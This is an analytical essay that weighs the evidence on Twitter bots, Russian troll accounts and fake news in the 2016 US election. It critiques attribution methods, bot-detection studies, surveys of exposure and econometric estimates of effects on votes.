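Twitter called an account Russian-linked if its owner had done any one of the following: created it in Russia, registered it with a Russian phone company or email address, used Cyrillic letters in the display name, often tweeted in Russian, or logged in from a Russian internet address even once.

A Russian-speaking student in Chicago could meet these conditions, and so could an American who once checked Twitter from a hotel in Moscow. If either also used software to tweet about the election, the account could be one of the 50,258. A definition this broad makes sense for a company trying not to miss anything, but readers can learn very little from it about who ran an account.

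The conditions could also miss a careful Russian operator. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Russian Active Measures Campaigns and Interference in the 2016 U.S. Election*, published in 2019, reports that IRA employees started work by switching on a service that hid their internet addresses. An employee who did this every day and gave the account an American name and email address might have met none of the conditions.

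Twitter's separate review of advertising shows that a single Russian characteristic can be weak evidence of who ran an account. The company examined nearly 6,500 accounts and found nine that had at least one such characteristic and had paid to promote election tweets that broke its rules. Two belonged to RT, a broadcaster that the Russian state funds openly. They spent $516,900 on Twitter advertising in 2016, including $234,600 on advertisements shown to Americans. The other seven, which Edgett describes as small and apparently unconnected advertisers, spent a total of $2,282.

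The Senate committee acknowledges that Twitter could not definitively link the 50,258 accounts to the IRA. But in the same sentence it says they illustrate "the scale of the effort emanating from Russia", which assumes they were part of one effort. Gizmodo went further and called them "linked to the Kremlin". Twitter's conditions support neither description. Some of these accounts may well have been run for the Russian state, but nobody has published evidence of how many.

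### People and automation at the Internet Research Agency

The evidence about the IRA is much better, because investigators and journalists could use internal documents and talk to former employees. The company belonged to Yevgeny Prigozhin, a businessman close to President Vladimir Putin, and the committee concluded that the Russian government had assigned and supported the company's interference in the election. The *Mueller Report* records criminal charges against 13 Russians and three Russian organisations.

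The IRA's work was labour-intensive. In 2015, according to press reports that the committee cites, about 400 employees worked 12-hour shifts in nearly 40 rooms, while managers watched them by camera and tracked page views and clicks. One employee, Ludmila Savchuk, had to produce five political posts, ten non-political posts and at least 150 comments per shift. The non-political posts, about cakes or favourite songs, made her invented persona believable. Employees could lose pay for copying old posts.

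The department that dealt with the United States had more than 80 employees by July 2016. Because people rather than software wrote the posts, employees worked day and night shifts to match American time zones and had lists of American holidays. Applicants to the better-paid group that posted on Facebook had to pass a test of their English and their grasp of American politics.

According to leaked documents from 2014, each employee was also to manage ten Twitter accounts and tweet 50 times a day. It is unclear whether the 50 tweets were per account or in total. If they were per account and used election hashtags, an employee who met the quota by hand would have been posting at the rate that the Oxford researchers treated as a sign of automation.

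Most IRA accounts probably posted far less. Darren Linvill and Patrick Warren at Clemson University, whose work the committee summarises, sorted 1,311 English-language IRA accounts into five types. The largest group, with 617 accounts, posed as right-wing Americans and posted 663,740 tweets between June 2015 and the end of 2017, an average of little more than one tweet a day per account. Many accounts were active for only part of that period and tweeted more often while active, but a search for extremely busy accounts would still have missed many of them. The second-largest group, of about 230 accounts, posed as left-wing Americans and attacked Clinton from the left.

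The *Mueller Report* states as fact that the IRA also ran a network of bots, but the published passage is partly blacked out and doesn't give the network's size.

The Senate committee is more cautious, writing that the IRA "probably used automated accounts" to tweet and retweet selected messages. It quotes Renée DiResta, who led one of the two research teams that analysed the companies' data for the committee. Her team found still-active bots that were likely part of a network the IRA had bought or repurposed. If so, other customers may have used the same bots before or afterwards, and some of the bots' tweets would have had nothing to do with Russia.

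BetaNews reports that the IRA's 3,814 accounts posted 175,993 tweets in the election period. Even if all of them were about the election, they would have made up less than 0.1% of all election tweets, judging by Dorsey's figures.

### Who retweeted the Russian trolls

If the IRA relied heavily on bots to amplify its trolls, bots should appear among the accounts that retweeted them. Badawy and colleagues searched 43.7 million election tweets for the 2,752 accounts on Twitter's first list. They found only 221, of which 85 had written tweets of their own, 861 in all. Other users retweeted the trolls 83,719 times.

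Three accounts received 89% of these retweets. @TEN_GOP, which several people close to Trump also shared, received 49,286. @Pamela_Moore13 received 16,532 and @TheFoundingSon 8,755. The trolls retweeted one another only 51 times, so few of these retweets came from the trolls promoting each other. Twitter likewise reported that a very small number of IRA accounts received most of the engagement.

The retweets came from 40,224 users, who averaged about two each. Botometer could not score 6,064 of them and labelled only 6% of the rest as bots. Even if all the unscored and flagged users were bots, bots would make up 20% of the users who retweeted the trolls.

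These are shares of users, not of retweets. Badawy and colleagues report how much the likely bots tweeted in total, but not how often they retweeted the trolls, so a few busy bots could have produced more than 6% of the 83,719 retweets. The collection also contains only tweets with certain election hashtags and keywords, so it would miss bots that promoted the IRA's tweets on other subjects. Still, most of the users who retweeted the trolls seem to have been real people.

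To classify users politically, the researchers first labeled about 29,000 who had shared links to well-known liberal or conservative websites. They then gave every other user the most common label among the accounts connected to that user by retweets, and repeated this step until the labels stopped changing. When they hid some of the original labels to test the method, it predicted about 91% of them correctly.

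Among the users with bot scores, 32,513 were conservative and 1,506 were liberal, a ratio of 22 to 1. According to the paper's abstract, conservatives retweeted the trolls "about 31 times more often than liberals". That figure is the ratio of conservative users (27,382) to liberal users (892), not of their retweets, and it includes only users who also wrote election tweets of their own.

The abstract also reports that most retweets of the trolls came from Tennessee and Texas, which is probably a mistake. The paper attributes 49,277 tweets to Tennessee, almost exactly the number of retweets that @TEN_GOP received. The researchers seem to have counted the trolls' claimed locations instead of the retweeters' locations.

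### Americans who used bots

Russia was only one possible source of bots. Woolley and Guilbeault (2017), in *Computational Propaganda in the United States of America*, describe about nine months of fieldwork during the 2016 campaign. They interviewed bot makers, digital strategists, security consultants, campaign staff and party officials. The fieldwork also included volunteering for Clinton and for her Democratic rival Bernie Sanders, and two visits to Trump's campaign headquarters, where entry was refused both times.

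Their most direct evidence comes from a woman they call Jane, who worked for the Republican National Committee and had worked on several prominent campaigns. Asked in May 2016 whether she had seen campaigns use social media bots, she replied, "Yes, absolutely." She said the tactic was common in presidential campaigns and in campaigns for lower offices, and pointed out that it was legal. She also thought it was a waste of money, because "likes and retweets don't equal votes". Several people who did digital work for campaigns were similarly sceptical.

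Bot makers and campaign staff said bots were meant to make a candidate look popular so that others would join in, push hashtags into Twitter's trending topics, and drown out opponents. One bot maker asked the researchers to imagine a person with a thousand accounts that each tweeted every minute, which would produce 1.44 million tweets a day.

The interviews are good evidence that some people in American politics knew about bots and considered them an ordinary tool, but they don't show who owned any particular bot. The paper doesn't report Jane naming any campaign, and the informants had reasons both to exaggerate their skills and to play down questionable tactics. The researchers found that people often contradicted one another. They also write of a "bipartisan range" of bot users, but the four informants they give pseudonyms were all on the Republican side.

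Woolley and Guilbeault think bots built by ordinary citizens probably spread the most propaganda. This is plausible, since anyone with some programming knowledge could run bots on Twitter. But Woolley and Guilbeault give no figures, and interviews with political professionals are not a good way to find out.

#### The bots that attacked Ted Cruz

The best-documented domestic case comes from the Republican primaries. In April 2016, Patrick Ruffini, a Republican strategist, published a list of nearly 500 accounts that he believed were bots. Hundreds of them had posted the same message, urging anyone who had received an automated phone call from Ted Cruz's campaign to report him to the Federal Communications Commission. Most had no followers, and they copied one another's tweets. Many disappeared or stopped posting soon after he published the list.

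Ruffini counted nearly 2 million tweets from these accounts in a month, or more than 130 a day each, so the accounts were almost certainly automated. About 400,000 of the tweets were about Trump. The accounts also retweeted Dan Scavino, Trump's social media director, nearly 15,000 times.

Retweets of Scavino don't show that Trump's campaign was behind the accounts, because anyone can retweet him. In their other 1.6 million tweets, the accounts posted advertisements alongside politics, and one account, @DyanNations, advertised fake followers. This looks like a network that sold its services, in which case whoever owned the accounts was probably not the person who wanted Cruz attacked.

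@DyanNations also posted Russian memes, and the Senate committee found that the IRA had attacked Cruz during the primaries. Neither fact is enough to attribute the network to Russia. A Trump supporter, the Trump campaign or the IRA could have rented it, and the tweets would have looked the same.

The Special Counsel's *Mueller Report* also does not settle whether Trump's campaign or its contractors ran their own bots. The investigation did not establish that the campaign coordinated with the Russian government on election interference, and it defined coordination as an agreement between the two. The campaign or its contractors could have run bots without such an agreement.

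### Woolley and Guilbeault's retweet networks

Woolley and Guilbeault asked whether bots were in a position to influence the discussion. They collected about 17 million tweets from 1.8 million users between 1 and 11 November 2016. BotOrNot classified 157,504 of these users and gave 15,805 of them, about 10%, a score above 0.5.

Rizoiu and colleagues later described the 157,504 accounts as a random sample, but the earlier paper doesn't say this. It says the remaining users had deleted their accounts or made them private, which is very unlikely to be true of 91% of the people who tweeted about the election. It is therefore unclear how the researchers ended up with these accounts.

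The researchers first built a network in which two users were linked if each had retweeted the other. Its largest connected part had 38,306 users, of whom 3,517 were labelled bots. They then looked for the network's core by removing less connected users. If the minimum is ten links, for example, one removes everyone with fewer than ten. Some of the remaining users lose links as a result, so one repeats the step until everyone left has at least ten links to others who are left. Nearly a third of the bots remained after this process.

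Woolley and Guilbeault conclude that bots "infiltrated" the core of the discussion and could spread propaganda from there. But bots that retweet one another can form a dense core without help from people. Bots also made up only 9% of this network, slightly less than their share of all the classified accounts.

The second measure was betweenness, or how often an account lies on the shortest path between two others. On this measure, 204 bots scored above the average for all users, and Woolley and Guilbeault infer that such accounts could control the flow of information. The inference is weak for retweets, because a path can link two accounts even if no message has travelled along it. For example, if Bob retweets Alice and Carol retweets a tweet Bob wrote himself, there is a path from Alice to Carol.

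The researchers also studied people who retweeted bots, and report a network of 15,904 humans and 695 bots, but these figures conflict with others in the paper. Only 122 of the bots had more than one retweet from a human, and those 122 were linked to an average of 40 humans each. Adding one person for each of the other 573 bots gives at most about 5,500 people, not 15,904. Whichever figure is right, only a small minority of the 15,805 bots received any retweets from accounts labelled human, though this leaves out retweets from the 1.6 million unclassified users.

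One of the five most retweeted accounts that Woolley and Guilbeault counted as bots was @TeamTrump, the official account of Trump's campaign. They knew that BotOrNot had trouble with organisations' accounts, and give @BarackObama as an example, but they left such accounts in. Some of the influence they attribute to bots therefore belonged to an account that the campaign ran openly.

Finally, they compared the largest group of connected bots on each side, 944 accounts using Trump's hashtags and 264 using Clinton's. They measured how often two accounts that were both linked to a third were also linked to each other. The rate was 0.01 in the Trump group, compared with 0.004 in random networks of the same size, which they take as a sign of coordination. The rate in the Clinton group was 0.009, no higher than chance for a network of its size.

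Friends of friends often know each other, so networks of real people also score higher than random ones. A group of real Trump supporters whom BotOrNot had mislabelled as bots could have produced the same result. The Trump group's larger size is also unsurprising, since Trump's hashtags attracted far more tweets than Clinton's from both people and bots.

The Senate committee nevertheless quotes the paper's conclusion that bots "reached positions of measurable influence", without mentioning any of these problems.

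### How much remains unattributed

Nearly all of the bot activity that researchers counted in 2016 has no known operator. In the Oxford data, highly automated accounts posted 17.9% of the election tweets, while the 50,258 accounts that Twitter linked to Russia posted about 1% by Twitter's count. Election tweets were defined differently in the two counts, so the comparison is rough. But even if the Russian state had run all of the linked accounts, more than nine tenths of the automated tweets would have come from somebody else. Some came from people misclassified as automated under the Oxford rule, and nobody knows how the rest divide between campaigns, companies, foreign governments and enthusiasts.

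Woolley and Guilbeault write that it is unknown who was responsible. The Senate committee relied largely on social media companies to identify Russian accounts, and concluded in 2019 that neither the companies nor the government knew the full scope of Russian activity.

Later disclosures revealed more about the IRA than about bots. In October 2018, Twitter published the tweets of the IRA accounts it had identified, which gave researchers a reliable list of trolls to study. In February 2023, after years of denying any connection to the IRA, Prigozhin said he had founded it and managed it for a long time. Neither disclosure shows who ran the 50,258 automated accounts, or the far larger number of suspected bots with no apparent link to Russia.

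## Surveys of people who were exposed

After Twitter published the Internet Research Agency (IRA) accounts it had identified, researchers could see what the trolls had written, but not who had received it. Eady and colleagues could work this out for a group of Twitter users they had surveyed during the 2016 campaign, because they had the tweets of every account those users followed.

The study comes much closer than any count of bots to testing whether false accounts changed votes, but it covers troll accounts rather than bots.

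### Reconstructing what was in people's feeds

The polling company YouGov surveyed 1,496 Americans who had agreed to share their Twitter usernames. It did so in three waves, the first in April 2016 and the last at the end of October. After the election, YouGov asked the same people whether they had voted, and for whom.

The researchers listed the accounts each respondent followed and retrieved everything those accounts posted in the eight months before the election, about 1.2 billion posts across all respondents. They then searched these posts for tweets from the IRA accounts, including tweets that others had retweeted.

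Co-author Joshua Tucker calls the result a good approximation of what could have appeared in respondents' feeds (interview in Hendrix, 2023, *Examining the Impact of Internet Research Agency Tweets*). It misses tweets that people found by searching.

The study's exposure figures are upper limits on what people saw. Tucker points out that someone who follows ten accounts and logs in every day will see all their tweets, while someone who follows 10,000 and logs in once a month will see very few.

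### Who had Russian tweets in their feeds

At least one IRA tweet appeared in the feeds of 63% of respondents. The same share of the roughly 51 million American adults on Twitter would be 32 million people. But 1% of respondents, about 15 people, accounted for 70% of all exposures to the Russian accounts, and 10% accounted for 98%.

The published totals allow a rough estimate of what this meant for each person. Tweets from Russian, Chinese, Iranian and Venezuelan influence campaigns appeared 786,634 times in respondents' feeds, and about 86% of these appearances were Russian:

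| Respondents | Share of Russian exposures | Average per person in eight months |
|---|---|---|
| Most exposed 1% | 70% | About 32,000 |
| Next 9% | 28% | About 1,400 |
| Remaining 90% | 2% | About 10 |

If people see about 5% of their feeds, the average person in the bottom row saw one Russian tweet or none during the whole campaign.

Few respondents followed the trolls themselves. Retweets by ordinary accounts made up most of the exposure, and 75% to 80% of it by election day. 1% of the Russian accounts produced 89% of the Russian content in people's feeds.

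In the last month of the campaign, respondents' feeds contained an average of about 4 IRA tweets a day, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians. The median number of IRA tweets was zero, so the average overstates how many were in a typical user's feed.

Strong Republicans had the most IRA tweets in their feeds, about nine times as many as Democrats or independents, and were also the least likely to need persuading. Some of the trolls posed as left-wing Americans, but the researchers found no sign that strong Democrats were heavily exposed too.

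### Whether opinions and votes changed

Because the most exposed people were already more Republican, Eady and colleagues compared each person's vote with the same person's preference in April.

Suppose Alice and Bob both preferred Clinton in April. Alice's feed then filled with IRA tweets, while Bob's contained none. If the tweets worked, people like Alice should have switched to Trump more often than people like Bob.

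The researchers gave each respondent a score of +1 for moving from Clinton to Trump, −1 for moving from Trump to Clinton and 0 for no change. A second version used the October survey instead of the vote. A third also counted people who abandoned their April preference by staying home or voting for a minor candidate, because the IRA may have wanted to discourage Clinton's supporters as well as convert them.

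None of the three scores had a statistically significant relationship with exposure, and all the estimates pointed slightly towards Clinton. That direction may mean little, because someone who already preferred Trump in April could score only 0 or −1, and Trump's supporters were the most exposed. However, the results were essentially the same when the researchers accounted for each person's April preference.

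The researchers also looked for changes in opinion. Respondents gave their positions on eight issues, such as a wall on the Mexican border and tariffs on China, and on a scale from liberal to conservative. They also placed Trump and Clinton on the same scales, and the researchers used the distance between the candidates as a measure of perceived polarisation. Of 36 estimates, two were statistically significant, which is about what chance would produce. Neither suggested that exposure had increased polarisation.

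A study can fail to find a significant effect simply because it was too small. The researchers therefore used equivalence tests, which check whether the data can rule out an effect above a chosen size. For 17 of the 18 opinion measures, they could rule out effects larger than a fifth of a standard deviation, but not smaller ones. If answers on a 100-point scale had a standard deviation of 30, for example, a fifth would be six points.

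### How large an effect the study could have missed

Eady and colleagues also estimated how respondents would have voted with no Russian tweets in their feeds. Compared with that scenario, they estimated that actual exposure lowered Trump's vote by 0.18 percentage points. The 90% interval runs from a loss of 1.15 points to a gain of 0.78, so the data are also compatible with no effect.

The researchers compare this result with Trump's 0.77-point win in Wisconsin, which they mistakenly call his closest. He won Michigan by about 0.2 points and Pennsylvania by about 0.7, so the top of the interval is larger than his margin in all three states.

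But those margins are shares of all voters, and the estimate applies only to Twitter users, about a fifth of adults. At the top of the interval, 0.78% of 51 million users, or about 400,000 people, would have switched from Clinton to Trump. Each switch changes the margin by two votes, so the total change would have been about 800,000 votes out of some 137 million, or 0.6 points. A shift of that size in every state would have decided Michigan but not Pennsylvania or Wisconsin, and Clinton needed all three to win.

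This arithmetic is rough, and the effect may have been uneven. But it would have changed the winner only if it was at the very top of the range and concentrated in decisive states. The study makes that unlikely but doesn't rule it out.

The concentration of exposure is also a problem, because fifteen people are far too few to show what 32,000 Russian tweets do to a person, particularly when the most exposed people were mostly committed Republicans. Eady and colleagues acknowledge that the same tweets might have affected a different audience differently.

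Exposure was also not random. Someone who was warming to Trump over the summer might have started following accounts that happened to retweet trolls. That would make the trolls look more persuasive than they were, so it can't explain why the study found no effect. But other hidden differences could have masked a real effect, and the researchers say they can't confidently call their estimates causal.

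The study's measurements also have gaps. IRA trolls had been tweeting since at least June 2015, so any opinions they changed before April 2016 are already included in the study's baseline. It relied on Twitter's list, which would omit any Russian accounts the company failed to identify.

### Facebook and indirect effects

The study came out in January 2023, and people immediately began arguing about what it proved. According to the journalism magazine CJR, the journalist Glenn Greenwald said it vindicated his view that "Russiagate" was a conspiracy theory. Jack Holmes of Esquire asked why anyone would study Twitter when Facebook was the focus of the Russian campaign, and compared this to studying "a minor stream to learn about the Mississippi River".

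Greenwald's conclusion goes well beyond the evidence. A finding that tweets had little effect doesn't show that Russia did not interfere, and the study doesn't cover the hacking and leaking of Democrats' emails.

Holmes has a point about the study's scope, as the researchers acknowledge. They had no comparable data from Facebook, which estimated that up to 126 million Americans could have received IRA content on its platform over two years. *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation* (Budak, Nyhan and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that IRA posts made up 0.004% of what Americans saw in their Facebook news feeds, or one item in 25,000. A large average effect seems implausible at that rate. But a minority may have been heavily exposed, as on Twitter, and the average doesn't show who they were.

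Eady and colleagues also suggest that the campaign's largest effect may have been to convince Americans that it had succeeded. Belief that Russia had swung the result could have damaged trust in elections even if the tweets changed no votes. This is speculation, since their survey did not test it.

### Twitter users in late 2017

*Assessing the Russian Internet Research Agency's impact on the political attitudes* (Bail, Guay and colleagues, 2019) was an earlier study of much the same question in a later period. It used a YouGov survey of 1,239 Republicans and Democrats who visited Twitter at least three times a week and answered the same questions in October and November 2017. Twitter gave the researchers a non-public list of 4,256 IRA accounts, so they could identify people who had first interacted with one between the two surveys.

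The researchers defined interaction broadly to include liking or retweeting a troll's tweet, following a troll, or following someone who mentioned one. After excluding people with earlier interactions, they compared 44 respondents who had interacted with a troll during the month with 1,106 who had not.

Interaction with the trolls had no significant effect on any of the six outcomes the researchers looked at. Four came from the survey: how warmly people felt about the other party, how they would feel about having its members as relatives or colleagues, and two measures of ideology. The other two were how many political accounts people followed and what share of those accounts belonged to their own side.

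Because the first analysis had only 44 people who had interacted with a troll and covered only one month, Bail and colleagues repeated it with YouGov's records of respondents' ideology from February 2016 to April 2018. They compared 213 people who had interacted with a troll with 1,017 who hadn't, and again found no significant effect. However, the longer records measured ideology only on a five-point scale from liberal to conservative, which would miss many smaller changes.

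Some people in the comparison group had probably seen IRA tweets too, which would make an effect harder to detect. Twitter had deleted the retweets of IRA tweets along with the originals, so Bail and colleagues couldn't count people who had received a troll's message through a friend's retweet. They expected this to make little difference, but Eady and colleagues later found that retweets were the main way people were exposed to IRA tweets in 2016.

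The study states that it can't settle what happened in 2016, because it did not measure voting and Twitter had suspended many of the trolls by late 2017, cutting the number active on a typical day from about 300 to 100. But it supports one of the later study's main findings. The people most likely to interact with trolls were very interested in politics and followed mostly political accounts from their own side, so they probably already had firm opinions. Even among these people, only about 0.1% of likes, mentions and retweets involved trolls.

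The evidence is mixed. *Reduced trolling on Russian holidays and daily US Presidential election odds* describes a working paper in which Twitter users changed how often they tweeted, and in what tone, after the IRA contacted them. The working paper calls these changes correlational. Tweeting more angrily also doesn't necessarily mean that someone changed their vote.

### How many people saw fake news, and how many remembered it

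Exposure to fake news was similarly uneven. In Grinberg and colleagues' panel of 16,442 registered voters on Twitter, 1% of members received 80% of the exposures to fake-news sources. About 16 people, or 0.1% of the panel, posted almost 80% of the fake-news links that members shared.

The heaviest consumers followed so many political accounts that their feeds were barely readable. The median member of this group had almost 4,700 political links a day in their feed, compared with 49 for the median panel member. A few such people greatly affect the totals. Fake-news sources supplied 5.0% of all political links in the panel's feeds, but when the researchers excluded the most extreme accounts, the average share per person was 1.18%.

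Voters in swing states had slightly more fake news in their feeds than voters in other states, but the difference was less than one percentage point and not consistent across political groups.

These numbers come from Twitter, but much of the fake news in 2016 circulated on Facebook. Allcott and Gentzkow (2017) lacked Facebook data, so for *Social Media and Fake News in the 2016 Election* they surveyed people instead. Three weeks after the election, they asked 1,208 American adults whether they recalled seeing each of a set of headlines before the vote. Some headlines were true, some were fake news that had circulated, and the researchers had invented the rest.

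About 15% of people recalled the average fake-news headline that had actually circulated, and about 14% recalled the average headline invented for the survey. Most of the apparent memories of fake news were therefore probably mistaken, and a survey without the invented headlines would have greatly exaggerated how many people had seen these stories.

The researchers used the difference, 1.2 percentage points before rounding, as their estimate of the share of adults who actually remembered a given fake story. The fake stories in the survey had averaged 386,000 Facebook shares, which implies about a 3% chance for every million shares that a given adult would remember a story. The 156 fake stories in their database had 38 million shares in total, so the average adult remembered about 1.14 of them.

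That estimate is imprecise. The data rule out a difference above 2.9 points, which would correspond to almost three remembered stories, but are compatible with no genuine memory at all. People must also have seen stories they later forgot. Two other methods gave similar totals. An upper estimate based on Facebook shares was about three stories read per adult, and an estimate based on web traffic was 0.64 visits per adult to 65 fake-news sites in the month around the election.

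Allcott and Gentzkow decline to say whether fake news decided the election, but they compare its possible effect with that of television advertising. Earlier research had found that one additional television advertisement changed vote shares by about 0.02 percentage points. If a fake story were as persuasive as an advertisement, the stories in their database would have changed vote shares by a few hundredths of a percentage point. A startling story, such as the false report that the Pope had endorsed Trump, could be more persuasive than an advertisement. But many people who read pro-Trump stories were already going to vote for him.

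Budak and colleagues review this and later research and conclude that exposure to false and extreme content is generally low and concentrated among people who seek it out. In web browsing data they cite from around the 2016 election, the fifth of Americans with the most conservative reading habits made 62% of the visits to untrustworthy sites. The review mistakenly gives 6.7% as the share of political links seen on Twitter that came from untrustworthy sources. That is Grinberg and colleagues' figure for links shared, and the figure for links seen is the 5.0% above.

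Other researchers are more worried. Scientific American describes a "vigorous debate" over the extent of the problem, and mentions a commentary in Nature arguing that online misinformation is a bigger threat to democracy than people think. Low average exposure doesn't fully answer these concerns, because a small group can do serious harm. Budak and colleagues accept this, and want researchers and platforms to pay more attention to the few people who consume the most misinformation. That makes sense for preventing violence, for example, but one would not expect many votes to change in a group of committed partisans.

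### What carries over to bots

None of these studies measured exposure to bots. Two counted tweets from IRA accounts or interactions with them, and the others counted fake news regardless of who shared it. Grinberg and colleagues screened bots out of their panel, but its members could still have followed bots.

A researcher who still had respondents' feeds from 2016 could search them for known bots, just as Eady and colleagues searched for trolls. But there is no trustworthy list of bots to search for. The lists that detection software produced also include enthusiastic Trump and Clinton supporters, so using them would mix exposure to bots with exposure to those supporters.

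Starting again with a new panel would be difficult. *How Twitter data sampling biases U.S. voter behavior characterizations* notes that large surveys and voter records are expensive, and *Misinformed about misinformation* reports that platforms have stopped sharing data with researchers.

The findings on persuasion probably apply to bots too. If full-time employees posing as Americans had no measurable effect on votes, simple scripts are unlikely to have been more persuasive per tweet.

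Bots can affect opinions, though. Bail and colleagues' survey was originally part of an experiment in which researchers offered people money to follow a bot that retweeted prominent members of the opposing party. They found that this could increase polarisation, so the bot apparently pushed some people away from the views it was spreading. Few voters in 2016 were paid to follow a bot, so the result may not apply to them.

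The average of four IRA tweets a day in people's feeds can't be used to estimate how many bot tweets appeared there. IRA accounts posted less than 0.1% of election tweets, while the best-known studies attributed almost a fifth to bots or highly automated accounts. Even if most of those accounts were mislabelled, bots probably tweeted far more than the trolls did. People's feeds may have contained many more bot tweets than IRA tweets, or very few if hardly anyone followed or retweeted the bots.

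A bot could also affect what voters saw without appearing in their feeds. If a thousand bots retweeted one of Trump's tweets, the retweet count shown under it rose by a thousand, and a voter might have taken the higher count as a sign of his popularity. Eady and colleagues' method would record only that the voter had received a tweet from a politician. To learn whether inflated counts matter, researchers could show people the same tweet with different retweet counts and compare their reactions.

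## Statistical estimates of an effect on votes

A working paper by three economists for the National Bureau of Economic Research calculated that bots helped Clinton in the 2016 election. Bloomberg's *Twitter Bots Helped Trump and Brexit Win, Economic Study Says* (May 2018) used a number from that paper to report that bots might explain 3.23 percentage points of Trump's vote, an effect that would easily have decided the election.

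A revised version, *Social media, sentiment and public opinions* (Gorodnichenko, Pham and Talavera, 2021), moves the calculation to an appendix and raises the number to 3.62.

### From bot tweets to percentage points

The economists reached 3.62 points as follows:

1. **Sort the tweets by candidate.** They collected tweets from 8 October to 8 December 2016 and kept about 7 million that contained keywords for one candidate and none for the other.
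2. **Separate bots from people.** They flagged an account on any day when it tweeted unusually often (the threshold was 10 tweets), tweeted at least five times between midnight and 6 am, or posted the same text at least three times. They also flagged new accounts with a high daily average. Accounts flagged on more than half of their days counted as bots. There were 1,754 of these, or 0.2% of all accounts.
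3. **Estimate how people respond to bots.** They divided the two months into ten-minute intervals and measured how much human tweeting rose after an unexpected rise in bot tweeting. People responded mainly to bots on their own side, and most of the response was over within a few hours.
4. **Remove the bots.** They used the model to work out what people would have tweeted without bots. On the day before the election, 48.09% of human tweets were pro-Trump. Without bots, the model puts the share at 54.13%, or 6.04 points higher.
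5. **Convert tweets into votes.** They compared states and found that a pro-Trump share of tweets one point higher went with a Trump vote about 0.60 points higher. Multiplying 6.04 by 0.60 gives 3.62.

Taken literally, this means that Trump would have won the popular vote comfortably if there had been no bots. The economists mention only in brackets that bots "helped" Clinton in their calculations. Their sentence giving the final number, that 3.62 points of the vote "could be rationalized with the influence of bots", is easy to misread. Mother Jones' *What Effect Do Twitter Bots Have on Elections?* (2018) pointed out within days of the working paper's release that the estimated effect favoured Clinton.

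### Why the conversion into votes fails

The last step is the weakest. Trump won more votes in states with more pro-Trump tweets because more of his supporters lived there. We can't infer from that how the vote would change if something else raised the number of tweets. If a bot prompts a committed Trump supporter in Ohio to tweet five times instead of once, the pro-Trump share of Ohio's tweets rises, but Trump gains no votes.

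The economists' results suggest that this is mostly what happened, since people responded mainly to bots they already agreed with. They write that the link between tweets and votes is "not causal" but that they can use it for prediction. The link might well be useful for predicting a state's vote from what its residents tweet unprompted, but not once bots are driving the tweets, which is the only case that matters here.

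The figure of 0.60 is imprecise even as a correlation. Its standard error is 0.19, so its plausible range is about 0.2 to 1.0, which gives a range of about 1.3 to 5.9 points for the final estimate. This second range does not include the uncertainty in any of the earlier steps.

The estimate also depends on a single day. According to Mother Jones, the model's largest effect was in the two weeks before the election, when pro-Trump tweeting stayed fairly strong but would have dwindled without bots. An estimate based on a different day could therefore have favoured Trump.

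Even the 48.09% is doubtful. In the economists' data, pro-Clinton tweets outnumbered pro-Trump ones from about five days before the election, but the Oxford data for 1 to 9 November has almost three pro-Trump tweets for every pro-Clinton one. The choice of keywords probably explains much of the difference, because the economists' published list of pro-Trump terms leaves out #MAGA.

### Problems with the model of tweeting

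The "without bots" comparison removes only the part of the bots' tweeting that earlier tweets and the time of day did not predict. That part averages out to zero over the two months, so the method can show bots pushing human tweeting up on one day and down on another, but not how much they added overall.

The model must also separate the bots' effect on people from people's effect on bots. The economists assume that people can respond to bots within ten minutes but that bots never respond to people that quickly. However, bots that automatically retweet people do respond that quickly. The first example of a bot in the paper's appendix is an account whose 19 printed tweets are all retweets.

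To defend the assumption, the economists cite a day in June 2016 when people tweeted much less about Brexit during two football matches, while the bots kept tweeting at their usual rate. This suggests that those bots were not simply copying people, but the evidence comes from a single day and from outside the US.

News could also have set off people and bots at the same time. The economists checked this by adding the number of election stories from 50 American news outlets to the model, and the results barely changed. The test is useful, but it can miss cases where people and bots both react to a remark in a televised debate before any outlet publishes a story about it.

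As in other studies, it is also unclear which accounts were bots. One of the paper's examples, @38_28_38, sounds like an angry person, since it insults opponents by name and tells one of them that he is about to disappear from the account's mentions.

The economists come closest to measuring persuasion when they test whether people changed sides. They counted how many of 14,124 active human accounts posted an original tweet for one candidate, then retweeted a bot supporting the other, and then posted an original tweet for that other candidate. About 6% did this at least once. The economists don't report how many people switched in the same way after retweeting a person, so the bots' role is unclear. A Clinton supporter who sarcastically used a Trump slogan would also count as having switched.

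Zaman (2018) reached a similar conclusion. It found that nearly two thirds of the political bots on Twitter before the election supported Trump, but that the smaller number backing Clinton were far more effective at shifting opinions. This result also concerns opinions on Twitter, not votes. The studies most often cited as evidence that bots influenced the 2016 result thus concluded that bots helped Clinton, who lost.

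### Russian retweets and Trump's polls

In a paper published in First Monday in July 2019, Damian Ruck and colleagues compared weekly opinion polls with the number of retweets that the IRA's troll accounts received. An extra 25,000 retweets in a week predicted a rise of about one percentage point in Trump's polls, and the prediction worked best a week ahead. The abstract, reproduced in beSpacific's *Internet Research Agency Twitter activity predicted 2016 U.S. election polls* (2019), calls these trolls "Twitter bots".

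The method, vector autoregression, first predicts each week's polls from the polls of earlier weeks, then adds the retweets from earlier weeks. If the predictions improve, the retweets contain information about later polls.

They can contain that information without affecting the polls. Similarly, a falling barometer predicts rain without causing it, because low air pressure affects both the barometer and the weather.

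For example, suppose the Republican convention made Trump's supporters more enthusiastic. They could retweet pro-Trump messages that evening, including some from Russian trolls they mistook for fellow Republicans. Polling companies need several days to interview people and publish the results, so Trump's poll numbers would rise later. The retweets would then predict the polls even if the trolls changed nobody's mind.

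Reason's *No, Russian Bots Didn't Cause Trump's Poll Numbers To Increase 1 Percent* (2019) quotes Ruck and colleagues as saying that they were testing "prediction, not causality" and that 25,000 retweets were unlikely to influence 1% of the electorate "in isolation". They controlled for the popularity of Trump's own Twitter account, which should capture some of the changes in his supporters' enthusiasm, but they could not control for what people saw in the American media.

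Reason suggests another common cause. As the primaries ended, Republicans who had opposed Trump began to support him, which would have raised both his polls and the audience for pro-Trump tweets. The retweets did not predict any change in Clinton's polls, although much of the Russian material attacked her. In The World's *Russian Twitter propaganda predicted 2016 US election polls* (2019), Ruck calls this result surprising and explains that the trolls reached conservatives who would not have voted for her anyway. Republicans uniting behind Trump would produce the same pattern even if the trolls had no effect.

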